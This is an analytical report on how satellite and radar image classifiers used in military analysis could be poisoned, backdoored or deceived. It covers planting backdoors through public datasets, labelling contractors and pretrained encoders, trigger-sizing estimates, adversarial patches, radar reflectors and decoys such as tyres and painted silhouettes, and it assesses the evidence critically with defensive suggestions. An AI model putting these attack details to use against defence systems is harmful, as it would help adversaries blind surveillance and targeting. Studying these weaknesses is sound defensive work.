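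A customer can also compare the picture with another company's picture of the same place on the same day. This would reveal an added or missing aircraft, but it would be much less useful against a faint trigger, because two companies' pictures always differ somewhat in colour, angle and sharpness.

### Public image collections

Developers often start with public collections. One of the best known is xView, which the NGA and the Department of Defense's innovation unit released in 2018. It contains about a million labelled objects in 60 classes, all in images from a commercial satellite.

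To change the official copy of such a collection, an attacker would need access to the host's server. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can reveal the change if the publisher recorded the code beforehand. It can't show that the data was sound when the publisher first released it. An attacker could therefore leave the server alone and publish a collection of his own, or a supposedly improved version of an existing one. (Some collections contain only web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and put different pictures there.)

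Releasing a dataset publicly lets many users look for mistakes, but it also gives an attacker the same images and labels that the developer will use. The attacker can then train a substitute model and test the poisoned data on it before publishing that data.

### Labelling contractors

A dishonest labeller usually can't add a trigger to the images, but he could plant a backdoor through the labels alone, as the FLIP attack did. He could also use something already in the images as the trigger, such as an unusual roof colour, or do without a trigger.

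*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) distinguishes the share of poisoned examples in the whole training set from their share in one class. The distinction matters for rare military objects. Suppose a set contains 100,000 labelled vehicles, of which 200 are missile launchers. A labeller who marks 100 of the launchers as trucks changes only 0.1 percent of all labels but half of the launcher labels.

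Sequoia is the NGA's labelling programme. Its price and purpose are known, but they don't show how the contractor screens its staff or how many people look at each image.

A supervisor can check labels by giving the same image to two labellers independently, and by mixing in images whose correct labels are already known. Both checks work well against one careless or dishonest labeller. They can fail if the labelling instructions are wrong, or if an object is too new for any of the labellers to recognise.

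### Pretrained models

Training an image model from scratch is expensive. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that this cost leads most users to rely on third-party encoders, often of uncertain provenance. An encoder is the part of a model that turns a picture into features. A developer can download one from a public hub, a website for sharing models, and add a small classifier trained on their own labelled images.

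*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) evaluates 89 foundation models for satellite images, which are large pretrained models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Two well-known examples, Prithvi (from NASA and IBM) and Clay, were trained on more data than any customer could look through by eye. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), Prithvi was trained on a million images of the continental United States, and Clay on 70 million samples from around the world, which take up 33.8 terabytes.

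*Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) describes two ways to plant a backdoor in an encoder. The attacker can train a clean encoder further so that images with the trigger lead to the answer he wants, or slip images with the trigger into the data someone else will use to train an encoder. *Mudjacking* (2024) notes that a classifier built on such an encoder inherits the backdoor even if the developer's own data and training are sound. One encoder can also contain several backdoors that affect different classifiers.

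Suppose the attacker has trained an encoder to give any image containing a certain mark the features of a civilian truck. A customer downloads the encoder and trains a classifier on correctly labelled trucks and launchers. The classifier learns which features belong to trucks, so it classifies a launcher with the mark as a truck. The attacker only has to guess that the customer will have a class for trucks.

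A checksum can show that the customer received the same file as the one on the hub, but not that the file is safe. An accuracy test would miss the backdoor, and tools that scan models for backdoors also have limits. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an image-encoder backdoor that fine-tuning activates, so a customer who tested the encoder only on arrival might find nothing wrong.

For some tasks, a developer can do without the downloaded parameters. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* compares pretrained Prithvi with a network of the same design trained from scratch. Pretraining raised the overlap between predicted and actual flooded areas from 80.67 to 81.26 percent, and the overlap for burned land from 72.26 to 73.62 percent. A developer with enough labelled images might accept the lower accuracy of training from scratch in order to know where the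 model came from. The difference in accuracy would probably be larger for a rare object with few labelled examples.

Some suppliers deliver numerical features instead of a model. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) describes Google's AlphaEarth Foundations, which provides ready-made features for places on Earth. A customer who receives only these features can't test the encoder that produced them.

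### Backdoor experiments on overhead images

According to Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi's *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022), Brewer, Lin and Runfola carried out the first backdoor experiment on satellite images. Their trigger, a white square of 25 by 25 pixels, had a large effect on classifiers that identify the type of scene in an image, but it was visible to anyone who looked at a poisoned image.

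Dräger and colleagues therefore tried to hide the trigger. They used a wavelet transform, a calculation that separates an image into a coarse version, which contains broad areas of light and colour, and the fine detail of edges and textures. They did the same with a second image, the trigger, and mixed only the coarse parts:

$$x'_{c}=(1-\alpha)\,x_{c}+\alpha\,t_{c}$$

Here $x_c$ is the coarse part of the ordinary image, $t_c$ is the coarse part of the trigger image, and $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength, which was 0.4 in the main experiments. The team combined the mixture $x'_c$ with the original image's fine detail to make the poisoned picture. If part of the original has a brightness of 100 and the same part of the trigger image has 150, the mixture has a brightness of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 150 = 120. Buildings and roads keep their outlines, but the area looks a little brighter.

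The trigger image combined ten pictures from ten categories. One version averaged them, and the other joined slices of them. The averaged trigger slightly changed the overall look of the poisoned images, while the sliced trigger left some visible bands.

The team tested the attack on four public datasets. UC Merced contains 2,100 aerial images in 21 categories, such as harbour, runway and airplane, at a resolution of 0.3 metres. AID contains 10,000 images from Google Earth in 30 categories, at resolutions from 0.5 to 8 metres. For these two datasets, a model assigns one label to each image, while the other two require a label for every pixel. Vaihingen contains 33 aerial images of a German town, 16 of them fully labelled, at a resolution of 9 centimetres. Zurich Summer contains 20 satellite images taken in 2002 at a resolution of 0.62 metres.

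The main experiments poisoned 30 percent of the training data, or 315 of the 1,050 training images from UC Merced and 1,500 of the 5,000 from AID. Each poisoned image received the label of the next category in the list. In the other two datasets, the experiments changed the labels of individual pixels in the same way.

The table gives some of the results in percent, with the score on clean images first and the attack success rate second. The first two columns are for a network called ResNet18, and their clean score is accuracy. The last two are for FCN-8s, and their clean score is the F1 score, which also counts missed and false detections in each class.

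| Trigger | UC Merced | AID | Vaihingen | Zurich Summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned model) | 95.7 / – | 94.7 / – | 82.5 / – | 78.2 / – |
| White square | 83.7 / 45.1 | 93.1 / 93.6 | 52.6 / 41.7 | 59.3 / 30.9 |
| Hidden, averaged | 92.2 / 73.3 | 91.7 / 96.2 | 75.2 / 86.4 | 74.6 / 87.0 |
| Hidden, sliced | 93.8 / 88.8 | 93.6 / 97.6 | 70.8 / 84.8 | 69.9 / 83.3 |

On AID, the white square worked about as well as the hidden triggers, and with three other networks it worked slightly better. On UC Merced, it succeeded less than half the time with ResNet18 and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. One possible reason is that the AID training set contained nearly five times as many poisoned examples. That would fit the finding from language models that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the two image sets also differ in other ways.

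The wavelet step mainly helps conceal the trigger. When the team mixed the averaged trigger directly into the UC Merced pictures at the same strength, the attack success rate was 71.3 percent, close to the 73.3 percent in the table, but the pictures looked blurrier.

These success rates are harder to interpret than most because Dräger and colleagues counted any wrong answer on a triggered image as a success, even if it wasn't the answer the attacker had chosen. The rates therefore include ordinary mistakes, and the unpoisoned ResNet18 misclassified 4.3 percent of clean UC Merced images. The tables also don't show how an unpoisoned model performs on images with the hidden trigger, so some of the errors may come from the changed colours rather than the backdoor.

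The attack is also easier to notice than it seems from the pictures, because every poisoned image has a wrong label. With UC Merced's categories in alphabetical order, an airplane is labeled a baseball diamond. A checker who compared ten random training images with their labels would find about three errors. Using less poison would make the attack harder to notice, and the team tried other rates, including 10 percent. None of these results shows that the attack would work with the tiny share of poison that a real attacker could probably add to a large archive.

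### Object detectors and radar images

A scene classifier gives one label to a whole image. Military analysts more often need a detector, which outlines each aircraft or vehicle and names its type. *BadDet* (2022) defines four kinds of backdoor for detectors. The trigger can make a false object appear, change the class of a nearby object, change the class of every object in the image, or make an object disappear. An attacker can plant the last kind by putting the trigger on objects in the training images and removing their outlines from the labels. In a crowded harbour or car park, a missing outline is much easier to mistake for an honest oversight than an airplane labelled as a baseball diamond.

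*DETOUR* (2026), which presents a newer attack on detectors, notes that researchers have studied detectors less than classifiers because a detector has to locate objects as well as classify them. It also describes AnywhereDoor, an attack in which one trigger can cause several kinds of error from any position in the image. A trigger that works from any position would be useful against satellite images, because developers usually cut these into smaller tiles and an attacker can't know where in a tile the trigger will appear.

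Small objects are another difficulty. A 4.5-metre car is about 15 pixels long in an image at 0.3-metre resolution, and a trigger on its roof would span only a few pixels. A method that works on street photographs, where a vehicle can fill much of the picture, may fail on satellite images.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images from radar echoes, by day or night and through cloud. Researchers have planted backdoors in classifiers for MSTAR, a public set of radar images of military vehicles, and FUSAR-Ship, a similar set of ship images. This SAR research is the published work closest to a military task, but changing pixels in a public dataset is far easier than changing what a radar records.

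*Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) argues that an adversary would find it hard to break into a radar system and edit its images. The paper therefore calculates where to place reflecting objects near a target to make a trained classifier misclassify it. *SAIPAS* (2025) proposes a similar attack and states that nobody has physically demonstrated one against a SAR system, because all the work described as physical relies on simulation. Both papers are about evasion, but a backdoor trigger would also have to be a pattern that real objects can produce in radar echoes.

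### Self-supervised and geospatial foundation models

Many newer experiments use self-supervised models, which learn from images without human labels. In contrastive learning, a common form of this training, the model learns to give similar features to two versions of the same picture, or to a picture and its caption, and different features to unrelated pictures. If a trigger appears mainly in pictures of trucks, the model can learn to give truck-like features to anything that has the trigger. When the training uses images alone, checking for false labels can't reveal the poisoning because there are no labels.

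An attacker can succeed by poisoning very little of the training data. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews an experiment by Carlini and Terzis in which poisoning less than 0.1 percent of the data gave an attack success rate above 90 percent. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.3 percent of a set of pictures and captions and reached a success rate of 99.99 percent, while clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points even under various defences. They assumed a powerful attacker, who might control the whole training process and publish the poisoned model.

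An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 percent of the roughly 15 million images used to train CGEarthEye, the Chinese satellite company's model, would have to alter about 15,000. Nobody could arrange that many scenes on the ground, but someone with access to the archive could alter the files with a program. The number needed might instead stay the same however large the archive is, as it did for the simplest backdoors in language models. No published test has settled which is true for satellite images.

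Both results come from ordinary pictures. *REOBench* (2025) claims to be the first robustness study of foundation models for satellite images, and says that earlier work had tested only models built for a single task. Pretrained satellite models give attackers a target, but the evidence that backdoors would survive in them still comes mainly from other kinds of images.

### Getting the trigger into the picture

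To hide a launcher using a backdoor planted through an archive, an adversary must also get the trigger into the new image of the launcher. He can add it to the image file or put a physical object on the ground that serves as the trigger.

Dräger and colleagues' hidden trigger changes the light and colour of the whole image, so no object on the ground could produce it. The attacker would need continuing access to the vendor's processing to add the trigger after the satellite took the picture and before the customer received it, which may be only hours later. Correcting the colours or compressing the file afterwards, whether by the vendor or the customer, could weaken the trigger.

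An attacker with that much access may not need a backdoor. He could remove the launcher from the picture or mount an evasion attack. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) shows an example in which barely visible changes made a network label an airplane as a runway. The backdoor's one advantage is that the simplest kind requires almost no knowledge of the target model (*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, 2022). Evasion attacks developed on a substitute model sometimes work on a secret one too, but Xu and colleagues report that their effect varies from model to model.

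An adversary using a physical trigger doesn't need access to the feed, because every satellite that passes overhead photographs the object placed beside the launcher. But the object has to be large. A white square 25 pixels wide would be 7.5 metres wide on the ground at 0.3-metre resolution, and nearly 19 metres at the 0.75-metre resolution of CGEarthEye's training images. It would also look like many ordinary roofs, which could activate the backdoor by accident. That would make the model less accurate and might alert the developer.

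The trigger also looks different from one picture to the next. Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, found that fixed-size triggers were the main reason for low success rates in the real world, because an object looks smaller from further away. Changes in light and rain also weakened the attack. They scaled the trigger to match each object and trained the detector on distorted versions of it. Scaling the trigger requires only changes to the training images, but training on distorted versions requires control of the training, so it would suit an attacker who publishes a pretrained model better than one who only poisons data.

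Distance is less of a problem from orbit, because a satellite photographs the ground from roughly the same height each time. But resolution varies when a customer combines images from several companies. Viewing angle, shadows, haze and season also change. Xu and colleagues report that viewing angle and change over time are key difficulties for physical attacks on overhead images. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, similarly conclude from ordinary photographs that physical triggers can work well but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

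Liang and colleagues tested a trigger resembling a QR code and found that its success rate fell from 99.99 percent in digital images to 65.03 percent in physical tests. If a satellite trigger had that physical success rate and each picture were an independent attempt, it would hide a launcher in all of three successive pictures only about 27 percent of the time. This estimate is rough because real pictures of one site aren't independent, but an adversary who has to stay hidden for weeks needs a much more reliable trigger than one who has to hide for a single pass.

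An adversary could also use real objects to plant the backdoor. Qian and colleagues report that Ma and colleagues planted one in a detector using correctly labelled images that could pass a human audit. A country could try something similar by putting the same large mark beside its transport aircraft for years, then moving the mark beside a bomber. It would not need access to any company, but the attack would work only if developers trained on enough pictures of its airfields and the detector gave more weight to the mark than to the bomber's shape. None of the experiments on overhead images tested this.

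### Attacks that need no trigger

An attack that uses wrong labels doesn't need a trigger. If a labeller marks half of the launchers as trucks, the model may miss launchers in any later picture without the adversary doing anything more. But the adversary can't turn the error on and off. It will also appear in every test that includes launchers, so a small test set labelled by a different, trusted team could expose it.

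Targeted poisoning is narrower than a backdoor because it aims at particular inputs. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* describes backdoors as more ambitious, since one trigger can cause errors on any image that contains it. A targeted attack needs no trigger, but methods such as feature collision start from the exact image the attacker wants misclassified, and he doesn't have satellite images that haven't been taken yet. He could order commercial images of his own site as substitutes, which might work for a fixed building seen under similar conditions but is less likely to work for a vehicle that can move or turn.

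If an adversary has an insider at a labelling firm, mislabelling a rare class therefore looks more practical than planting a backdoor with a hidden trigger. Without an insider, publishing a poisoned pretrained model requires the least access, but the adversary must persuade a defence developer to use it and must still supply the trigger later. These judgements consider only access, because the experiments used different images, amounts of poison and definitions of success, so their success rates can't be compared.

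There is little evidence from defence systems themselves. geoLab's *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)*, which began in 2019 at William & Mary, an American university, calls models that analyse satellite images a critical part of national security infrastructure and says relatively little is known about how vulnerable they are to attack. Dräger and colleagues used public pictures of farms, harbours and towns. MSTAR does contain images of military vehicles, but it can't show how an agency reviews its labels, how often it retrains its models or whether it accepts pretrained encoders from outside. An agency could find out part of how vulnerable its models are by mislabelling some examples of one rare class in a copy of its training data, training a model on that copy and checking whether its usual acceptance tests detect the change.

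## Objects on the ground arranged to deceive imaging sensors

An adversary without access to an archive, a labelling firm or a model still controls the ground that the sensor records. He can park dummy equipment where a satellite will photograph it, cover real equipment so that it looks like something else, or set out objects that strongly reflect radar. The image file is authentic, so a checksum does not detect the deception.

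A decoy has to imitate whatever the sensor measures. A camera records reflected light, so paint on tarmac can imitate an aircraft seen from above. But paint casts no shadow, gives off no engine heat and returns no radar echo like an aircraft's. A dummy made of wood or rubber adds height and a shadow, but it still needs metal parts to resemble an aircraft on radar and a heat source to resemble one in infrared. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reports that General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, described the same difficulty that year. He argued that an inflatable F-35 would no longer fool anyone, because modern algorithms also check for an aircraft's signature and its "pattern of life", the routine activity around it.

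### Tyres, paint and dummy launchers

In 2023, satellites photographed Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Russia's Engels-2 air base with tyres laid across them. Later pictures showed other aircraft covered in tyres. By October 2024, Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024), which cites The Barents Observer.

The best-known explanation for the tyres comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. At a panel in September 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, she asked the audience to imagine a model looking for planes in pictures taken from above. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She did not name Russia in that remark,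 give test results or say that the tyres had saved any aircraft. The War Zone nevertheless ran a headline saying that the US military had confirmed Russia's purpose.

The War Zone also cites circumstantial evidence that the tyres were meant to confuse sensors. They appeared at about the time Ukraine began using a version of its Neptune missile with an infrared imaging seeker, and after it had received Storm Shadow missiles, which also have one. Such a seeker compares its image with stored images of the target, and tyres could break up an aircraft's outline in infrared. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* adds that a Russian channel that posted one of the pictures asked for light shelters at airfields rather than hardened ones, which suggests more concern about sensors than about blast. Others think the tyres give some physical protection against drones, and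 they could do both. Russia has offered no explanation, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*.

The pictures show that Russia used the tyres, most likely to confuse image-matching software. None of these accounts shows whether the tyres worked. A missile seeker that compares what it sees with stored pictures works differently from a model that searches satellite images for aircraft, so tyres that confuse one might not confuse the other.

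Russia has also painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, beside the real bombers. A painted submarine with a fake sail (the tower on top of the hull) appeared at a naval base. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* describes Black Sea Fleet warships with large areas covered in black, infrared-suppressing paint so that their outlines no longer match a missile's stored images. The outlet again inferred what the paint was for.

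In the 2026 war, Iran relied heavily on decoys. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*, citing a New York Times report on US intelligence assessments, says that many of the sites struck probably contained dummy installations, which made it hard to judge the damage to Iran's missile forces. The United States claimed to have struck more than 11,000 targets in five weeks. US forces used Maven Smart System, but the article doesn't show whether software, analysts or both mistook the dummies for real installations.

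Some stories about Iranian decoys are doubtful or false. On March 4, Israel's military published infrared footage of a strike on what it called a Mi-17 helicopter (JNS, *IDF airstrike obliterates IRGC military helicopter*). NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?* reports that critics argued the missile had hit a painting, while others said the movement of the smoke suggested a real target. No official has confirmed that it was a decoy. *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* (Manojlović, 2026) found that a widely shared satellite picture of bombed aircraft paintings was an AI-generated fake.

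An adversary can also deceive with real equipment. Before the war, US warplanes were parked in southern Israel as a deliberate distraction while Israel prepared its own jets at a base in the north, according to Michigan Public (2026). Iran was perhaps watching through Chinese satellite images. A model could have counted the aircraft in the south correctly, but anyone who took that count as a sign of where an attack would start would have been wrong.

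### Calculated patterns and what the attacker must know

Unlike tyres and paint, an adversarial patch usually requires knowledge of the model. It is a printed or painted pattern that the attacker calculates, using the target model or a substitute, to make the model miss an object or misidentify it. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study carried out at RAND, an American research organisation, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Department of Defense than academic research implies. They judged that the attacks demand too much knowledge and are too hard to deliver in the field, and that simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective.

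In a scenario from Zhang and colleagues, US forces look for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted signals. Software screens the data, and people check only what the software reports, so nobody looks at an object that the software misses. Zhang and colleagues assume that the enemy cannot alter images inside the US network, because an intruder there could do far worse things. The enemy must therefore change the objects or the signals it sends.

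They began by measuring how much knowledge of the model helps an attacker. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories, such as cars, ships and dogs. It classified 73 percent of clean test pictures correctly. They then altered the pictures with the fast gradient sign method:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

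This attack changes the picture $x$ to raise the loss $\ell$, which training lowers by changing the parameters $\theta$. For each pixel, the gradient $\nabla_x$ shows whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by the small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. An attacker who lacks the model calculates the gradient on a substitute model.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
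|---|---|
| The model's parameters, design and training data | 8% |
| Its design and training data | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Guessing would give 10 percent, since the ten categories are equally common. Keeping everything secret therefore preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy in this test. Secrecy may help more in practice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker's substitute closely resembled the target because the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike. When they blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 20 percent.

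They also tried two defences. A developer could split the training data, build a separate model on each part and replace the one in use if an enemy stole it. But each model was weaker because it had only a third of the data, and the attacker with no knowledge cut the models' accuracy to between 10 and 12 percent. Scrambling the pixels before the model received them made the attacks much less effective, but it lowered the model's accuracy by about 20 percent.

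All of this assumes that the attacker can edit every pixel of an image, which nobody can do by rearranging objects on the ground. The test shows how attacks carry over from one model to another, but not whether they still work when printed, viewed from a distance and exposed to weather.

### Patches on a moving Jeep

Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler around a high desert site with some buildings and dense foliage. A drone filmed it from heights between ground level and 400 feet, with and without printed patches on the Jeep and along its route. One of the patches was designed to work at different sizes. The team analysed the video with three detectors it had trained, one on the satellite collection xView, one on overhead pictures of cars and one on RAND's own drone images of a Humvee. The attacker had full knowledge of all three detectors, which is the best case for an attack.

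When the team added the patches digitally to the detectors' own datasets, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed patches were much less effective. From about 100 feet up, they made detectors outline the Jeep as two separate objects. At higher altitudes they stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

The gap between the two results is hard to interpret because the digital test used the detectors' own images, while the field test used a vehicle that none of them had a category for. The xView detector often classified the Jeep as a building even without a patch, although all three detectors outlined it in most frames. Zhang and colleagues also give only example frames from the field test, with no detection rate, so the results show the height at which the patches stopped working but not how reliably they worked below it.

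Altitude matters only because it affects how many pixels cover the pattern. If the drone's lens had a field of view of 80 degrees, a common value, and the video was 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel would cover a little under 3 centimetres of ground from 100 feet. A satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels would be about eleven times coarser, so a patch one metre wide that barely worked on the Jeep would have to be about eleven metres wide to work from orbit. Zhang and colleagues give a much larger size, at least that of a football field, for sensors up to 250 kilometres away, but they don't show the calculation. Either size is too large for a moving vehicle, which leaves only fixed or rarely moved targets.

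They add a second argument about moving vehicles. Even if a patch fooled the model in 99 percent of video frames, they calculate, the model would still detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it. If $p$ is the attack success rate and $\tau$ is the time between independent chances to detect the vehicle, the average wait for a detection is

$$T=\frac{\tau}{1-p}$$

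At 30 frames a second, $\tau$ is 1/30 of a second and $T$ is 3.3 seconds. The study assumes, in a note, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. This is unlikely, because two frames taken 1/30 of a second apart are almost identical, and a patch that fools the model in one will usually fool it in the next. If the view changed enough to make errors independent only once a second, the average wait would be 100 seconds. If it took ten seconds, the wait would be nearly 17 minutes. The actual wait depends on how the aircraft flies, since a drone that circles its target changes the view faster than one that hovers.

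The argument does not apply to satellites, because a still camera gives the detector far fewer frames than video does. Zhang and colleagues see no practical difference between the two, since a detector analyses video one frame at a time. But with one picture a day and the same 99 percent success rate, the average wait for the attack to fail would be 100 days.

### Reflectors and interference in radar images

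Metal surfaces at right angles to each other return strong echoes, so most man-made objects look bright in a radar image. A corner reflector, three metal plates joined like the corner of a box, uses this effect to send the radar's pulse straight back. Size matters much less for a reflector than for a printed patch. A reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross section of 500 square metres, enough to obscure things nearby. It is also cheap and easy to carry.

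Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors in simulation, using images of ten types of military vehicle from MSTAR, the public radar collection, pasted into larger radar scenes. They measured detection by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 percent and is higher when a detector both outlines vehicles correctly and names their types correctly.

| Condition | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
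| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

The team also searched for the best positions for three reflectors in a few scenes and found that they did the most damage when concentrated near one vehicle. An adversary would therefore need several reflectors for every vehicle he wanted to protect. Each reflector would also show up as a bright spot that simple software can find without AI and that might prompt someone to send a camera to look. Zhang and colleagues call the tactic a poor choice for this reason and because retraining almost entirely cancelled its effect.

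The retraining result depends on correct labels, which the team could supply because they knew from the simulation which vehicle was under each reflector. In the field, someone would have to identify the vehicle from another source before the model could learn it. The retraining also used reflectors in the same central position as before, so it doesn't show how the model would perform if an enemy moved them. Zhang and colleagues did not test larger reflectors, which they expect could hide a vehicle completely. All of this evidence comes from simulation, as does the work on radar attacks described earlier.

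Interference adds energy to the radar image without an object to reflect it. A transmitter that sends noise on the radar's frequency can hide part of a scene, though the noise reveals that someone is interfering. Digital radio frequency memory, a more precise method, records the radar's pulse and sends back altered copies, which can look like echoes from a place where nothing stands. These copies could fool people as well as software, so Zhang and colleagues see no reason for an enemy to settle for a signal that fools only a model. The method requires accurate tracking of the radar, and they left its effectiveness to a separate study. They dismissed three other ways of hiding from radar. An adversary can't keep an object in a mountain's radar shadow without controlling the viewing angle, radar-absorbing paint costs too much for most ground equipment, and power lines obscure only small stationary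 objects nearby.

They conclude that AI adds no new weakness to radar in the field, because the methods that would work exploit the radar itself. That is a reasonable reading of their results for present-day detection. It matters less to a developer who stores the images to train later models, because a false echo can mislead those models whether it exploited the radar or the software.

### Intercepted speech and combined sensors

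In the signals part of the scenario, the enemy alters his own radio messages so that software can't identify the speaker but his listeners still understand him. Zhang and colleagues tested this on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. The software identified the speaker correctly 82 percent of the time on average. An adversarial attack that adds calculated, inaudible noise lowered this to 70 percent. Making the recording quieter lowered it to 75 percent, ordinary static to 56 percent, and a reduced sampling rate to 32 percent. Cutting the sampling rate by only 10 percent lowered accuracy considerably, though listeners couldn't hear the difference.

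This comparison is the clearest support for the claim that simple methods can beat sophisticated ones, but it was not quite fair. The team used the adversarial attack against speaker identification, although it was designed to corrupt transcripts. In one demonstration, it changed the transcript of "we plan on retreating" to "continue forward" with no audible change to the recording. The attack was also harder to detect than the simple methods, which left clear statistical traces. However, it failed when the team played the altered recording into a microphone and sent it by radio.

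Zhang and colleagues are less confident about speech than about images. They cite FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition that doesn't need the model's parameters. It succeeded in 70 to 100 percent of over-the-air tests, though these took place in quiet rooms with the speaker next to the microphone. They write that such attacks could be approaching operational relevance.

Zhang and colleagues' last argument is that several sensors are harder to fool than one, since a printed patch doesn't affect radar or intercepted radio. They analysed a 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, rather than testing a combined system. In that accident, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before impact and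 discarded the record of her movement each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system keep tracking each object even when its classification changes. The accident shows that sensors can fail together by chance, but not how often an enemy could make them do so.

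### How far RAND's conclusion reaches

The study gives good reason to doubt that a printed pattern could hide a moving vehicle from a distant camera. Its title and summary suggest a broader conclusion, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

Zhang and colleagues say they studied only hiding and left decoys for future work, partly because of limited time and partly because their sponsor preferred it. Yet Iran used dummy installations on a large scale. Decoys are also easier to design than patches, because the designer can copy the real object's appearance and doesn't have to find a weakness in the model.

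They leave out digital attacks because, they argue, an enemy would first have to enter the US network. That argument is also weaker for commercial data, since an insider at an image company would not need to enter that network.

The study doesn't deal with poisoning either. All its models are finished when the attack begins, and retraining appears only as a remedy.

In a 2026 backdoor experiment by Liang and colleagues, the trigger lost about a third of its success rate in physical tests, which supports the view that attacks weaken outside the computer. Yet an attack that still works about two times out of three would be useful to many adversaries. The attacker in the experiment had tampered with the model beforehand, so the result doesn't predict what a patch would do to an untouched satellite detector.

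The tyres fit RAND's reasoning because they are a cheap covering that requires no calculation and no access to a model, the sort of method that Zhang and colleagues expected an enemy to prefer. If Moore is right that many models fail on them, the risk to military image analysis could be considerable even though the risk from calculated patches is small.

### From a staged scene to the next model

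Objects arranged to fool a model can also corrupt the data used to train it. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (National Academies, 2023), a chapter on testing AI for the US Air Force, lists camouflage, concealment and deception among the ways to poison training data and labels. It also identifies retraining as an opportunity for poisoning, because developers update the model with data from an environment that the adversary partly controls.

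Decoys do this when someone records them as real. Suppose an archive holds 300 pictures of real bombers, which cast shadows, and 100 pictures of painted silhouettes, which don't. If labellers recognise all the paint, the model learns that a bomber shape without a shadow is not a bomber. If they mark 60 of the silhouettes as bombers, training moves the model's estimate for such a picture towards the share of its labels that say "bomber":

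$$p=\frac{n_{\text{bomber}}}{n_{\text{bomber}}+n_{\text{painted}}}=\frac{60}{60+40}=0.6$$

A system that reports anything scored above 0.5 will then report later silhouettes as bombers. Adding thousands more pictures of real bombers would help little, because those bombers have shadows and the model would learn almost nothing from them about shapes without shadows. The result depends on how often the labellers are wrong about the silhouettes. The numbers are invented, and a real model might not separate the two groups so neatly, particularly in blurred pictures.

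Labellers who have been fooled by painted aircraft may also start to mark real bombers as fakes when cloud cover leaves them without shadows. A model trained on their labels would then learn to ignore real aircraft on overcast days.

Real objects can also mislead a model if its training pictures only show them in disguise. If every training picture of a new bomber shows it with tyres on its wings, the model may learn to identify the bomber by the tyres. The adversary could then remove the tyres to hide the bomber, or put them on an old transport plane so that the model classifies it as a bomber. This would be a clean-label backdoor with the tyres as its trigger. A weapon that its owner has always kept under covers is a much better candidate than the Tu-95, because archives contain many years of pictures of the Tu-95 without tyres, from which a model can learn what the rest of the aircraft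 looks like.

Whether a decoy ends up mislabeled in training data depends on what people learn about it after the picture is taken. The Israeli military described the target in the disputed helicopter footage as a Mi-17. If critics are right that it was a painted image, footage stored under that description would be a false example of the helicopter. The same problem arises on a larger scale with the Iranian launch sites, where US intelligence could not readily tell how much of the damage was real. An archive that recorded each strike there as a hit on a genuine target would contain an unknown number of false examples. None of the accounts of the war shows that anyone trained a model on such records.

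The adversary also needs images of his scene to enter the training set. A painted silhouette is more likely to be included than a dummy that stands for a week, because it stays in place for months and appears in every clear picture of the base. This is useful when developers sample only a few images of each site.

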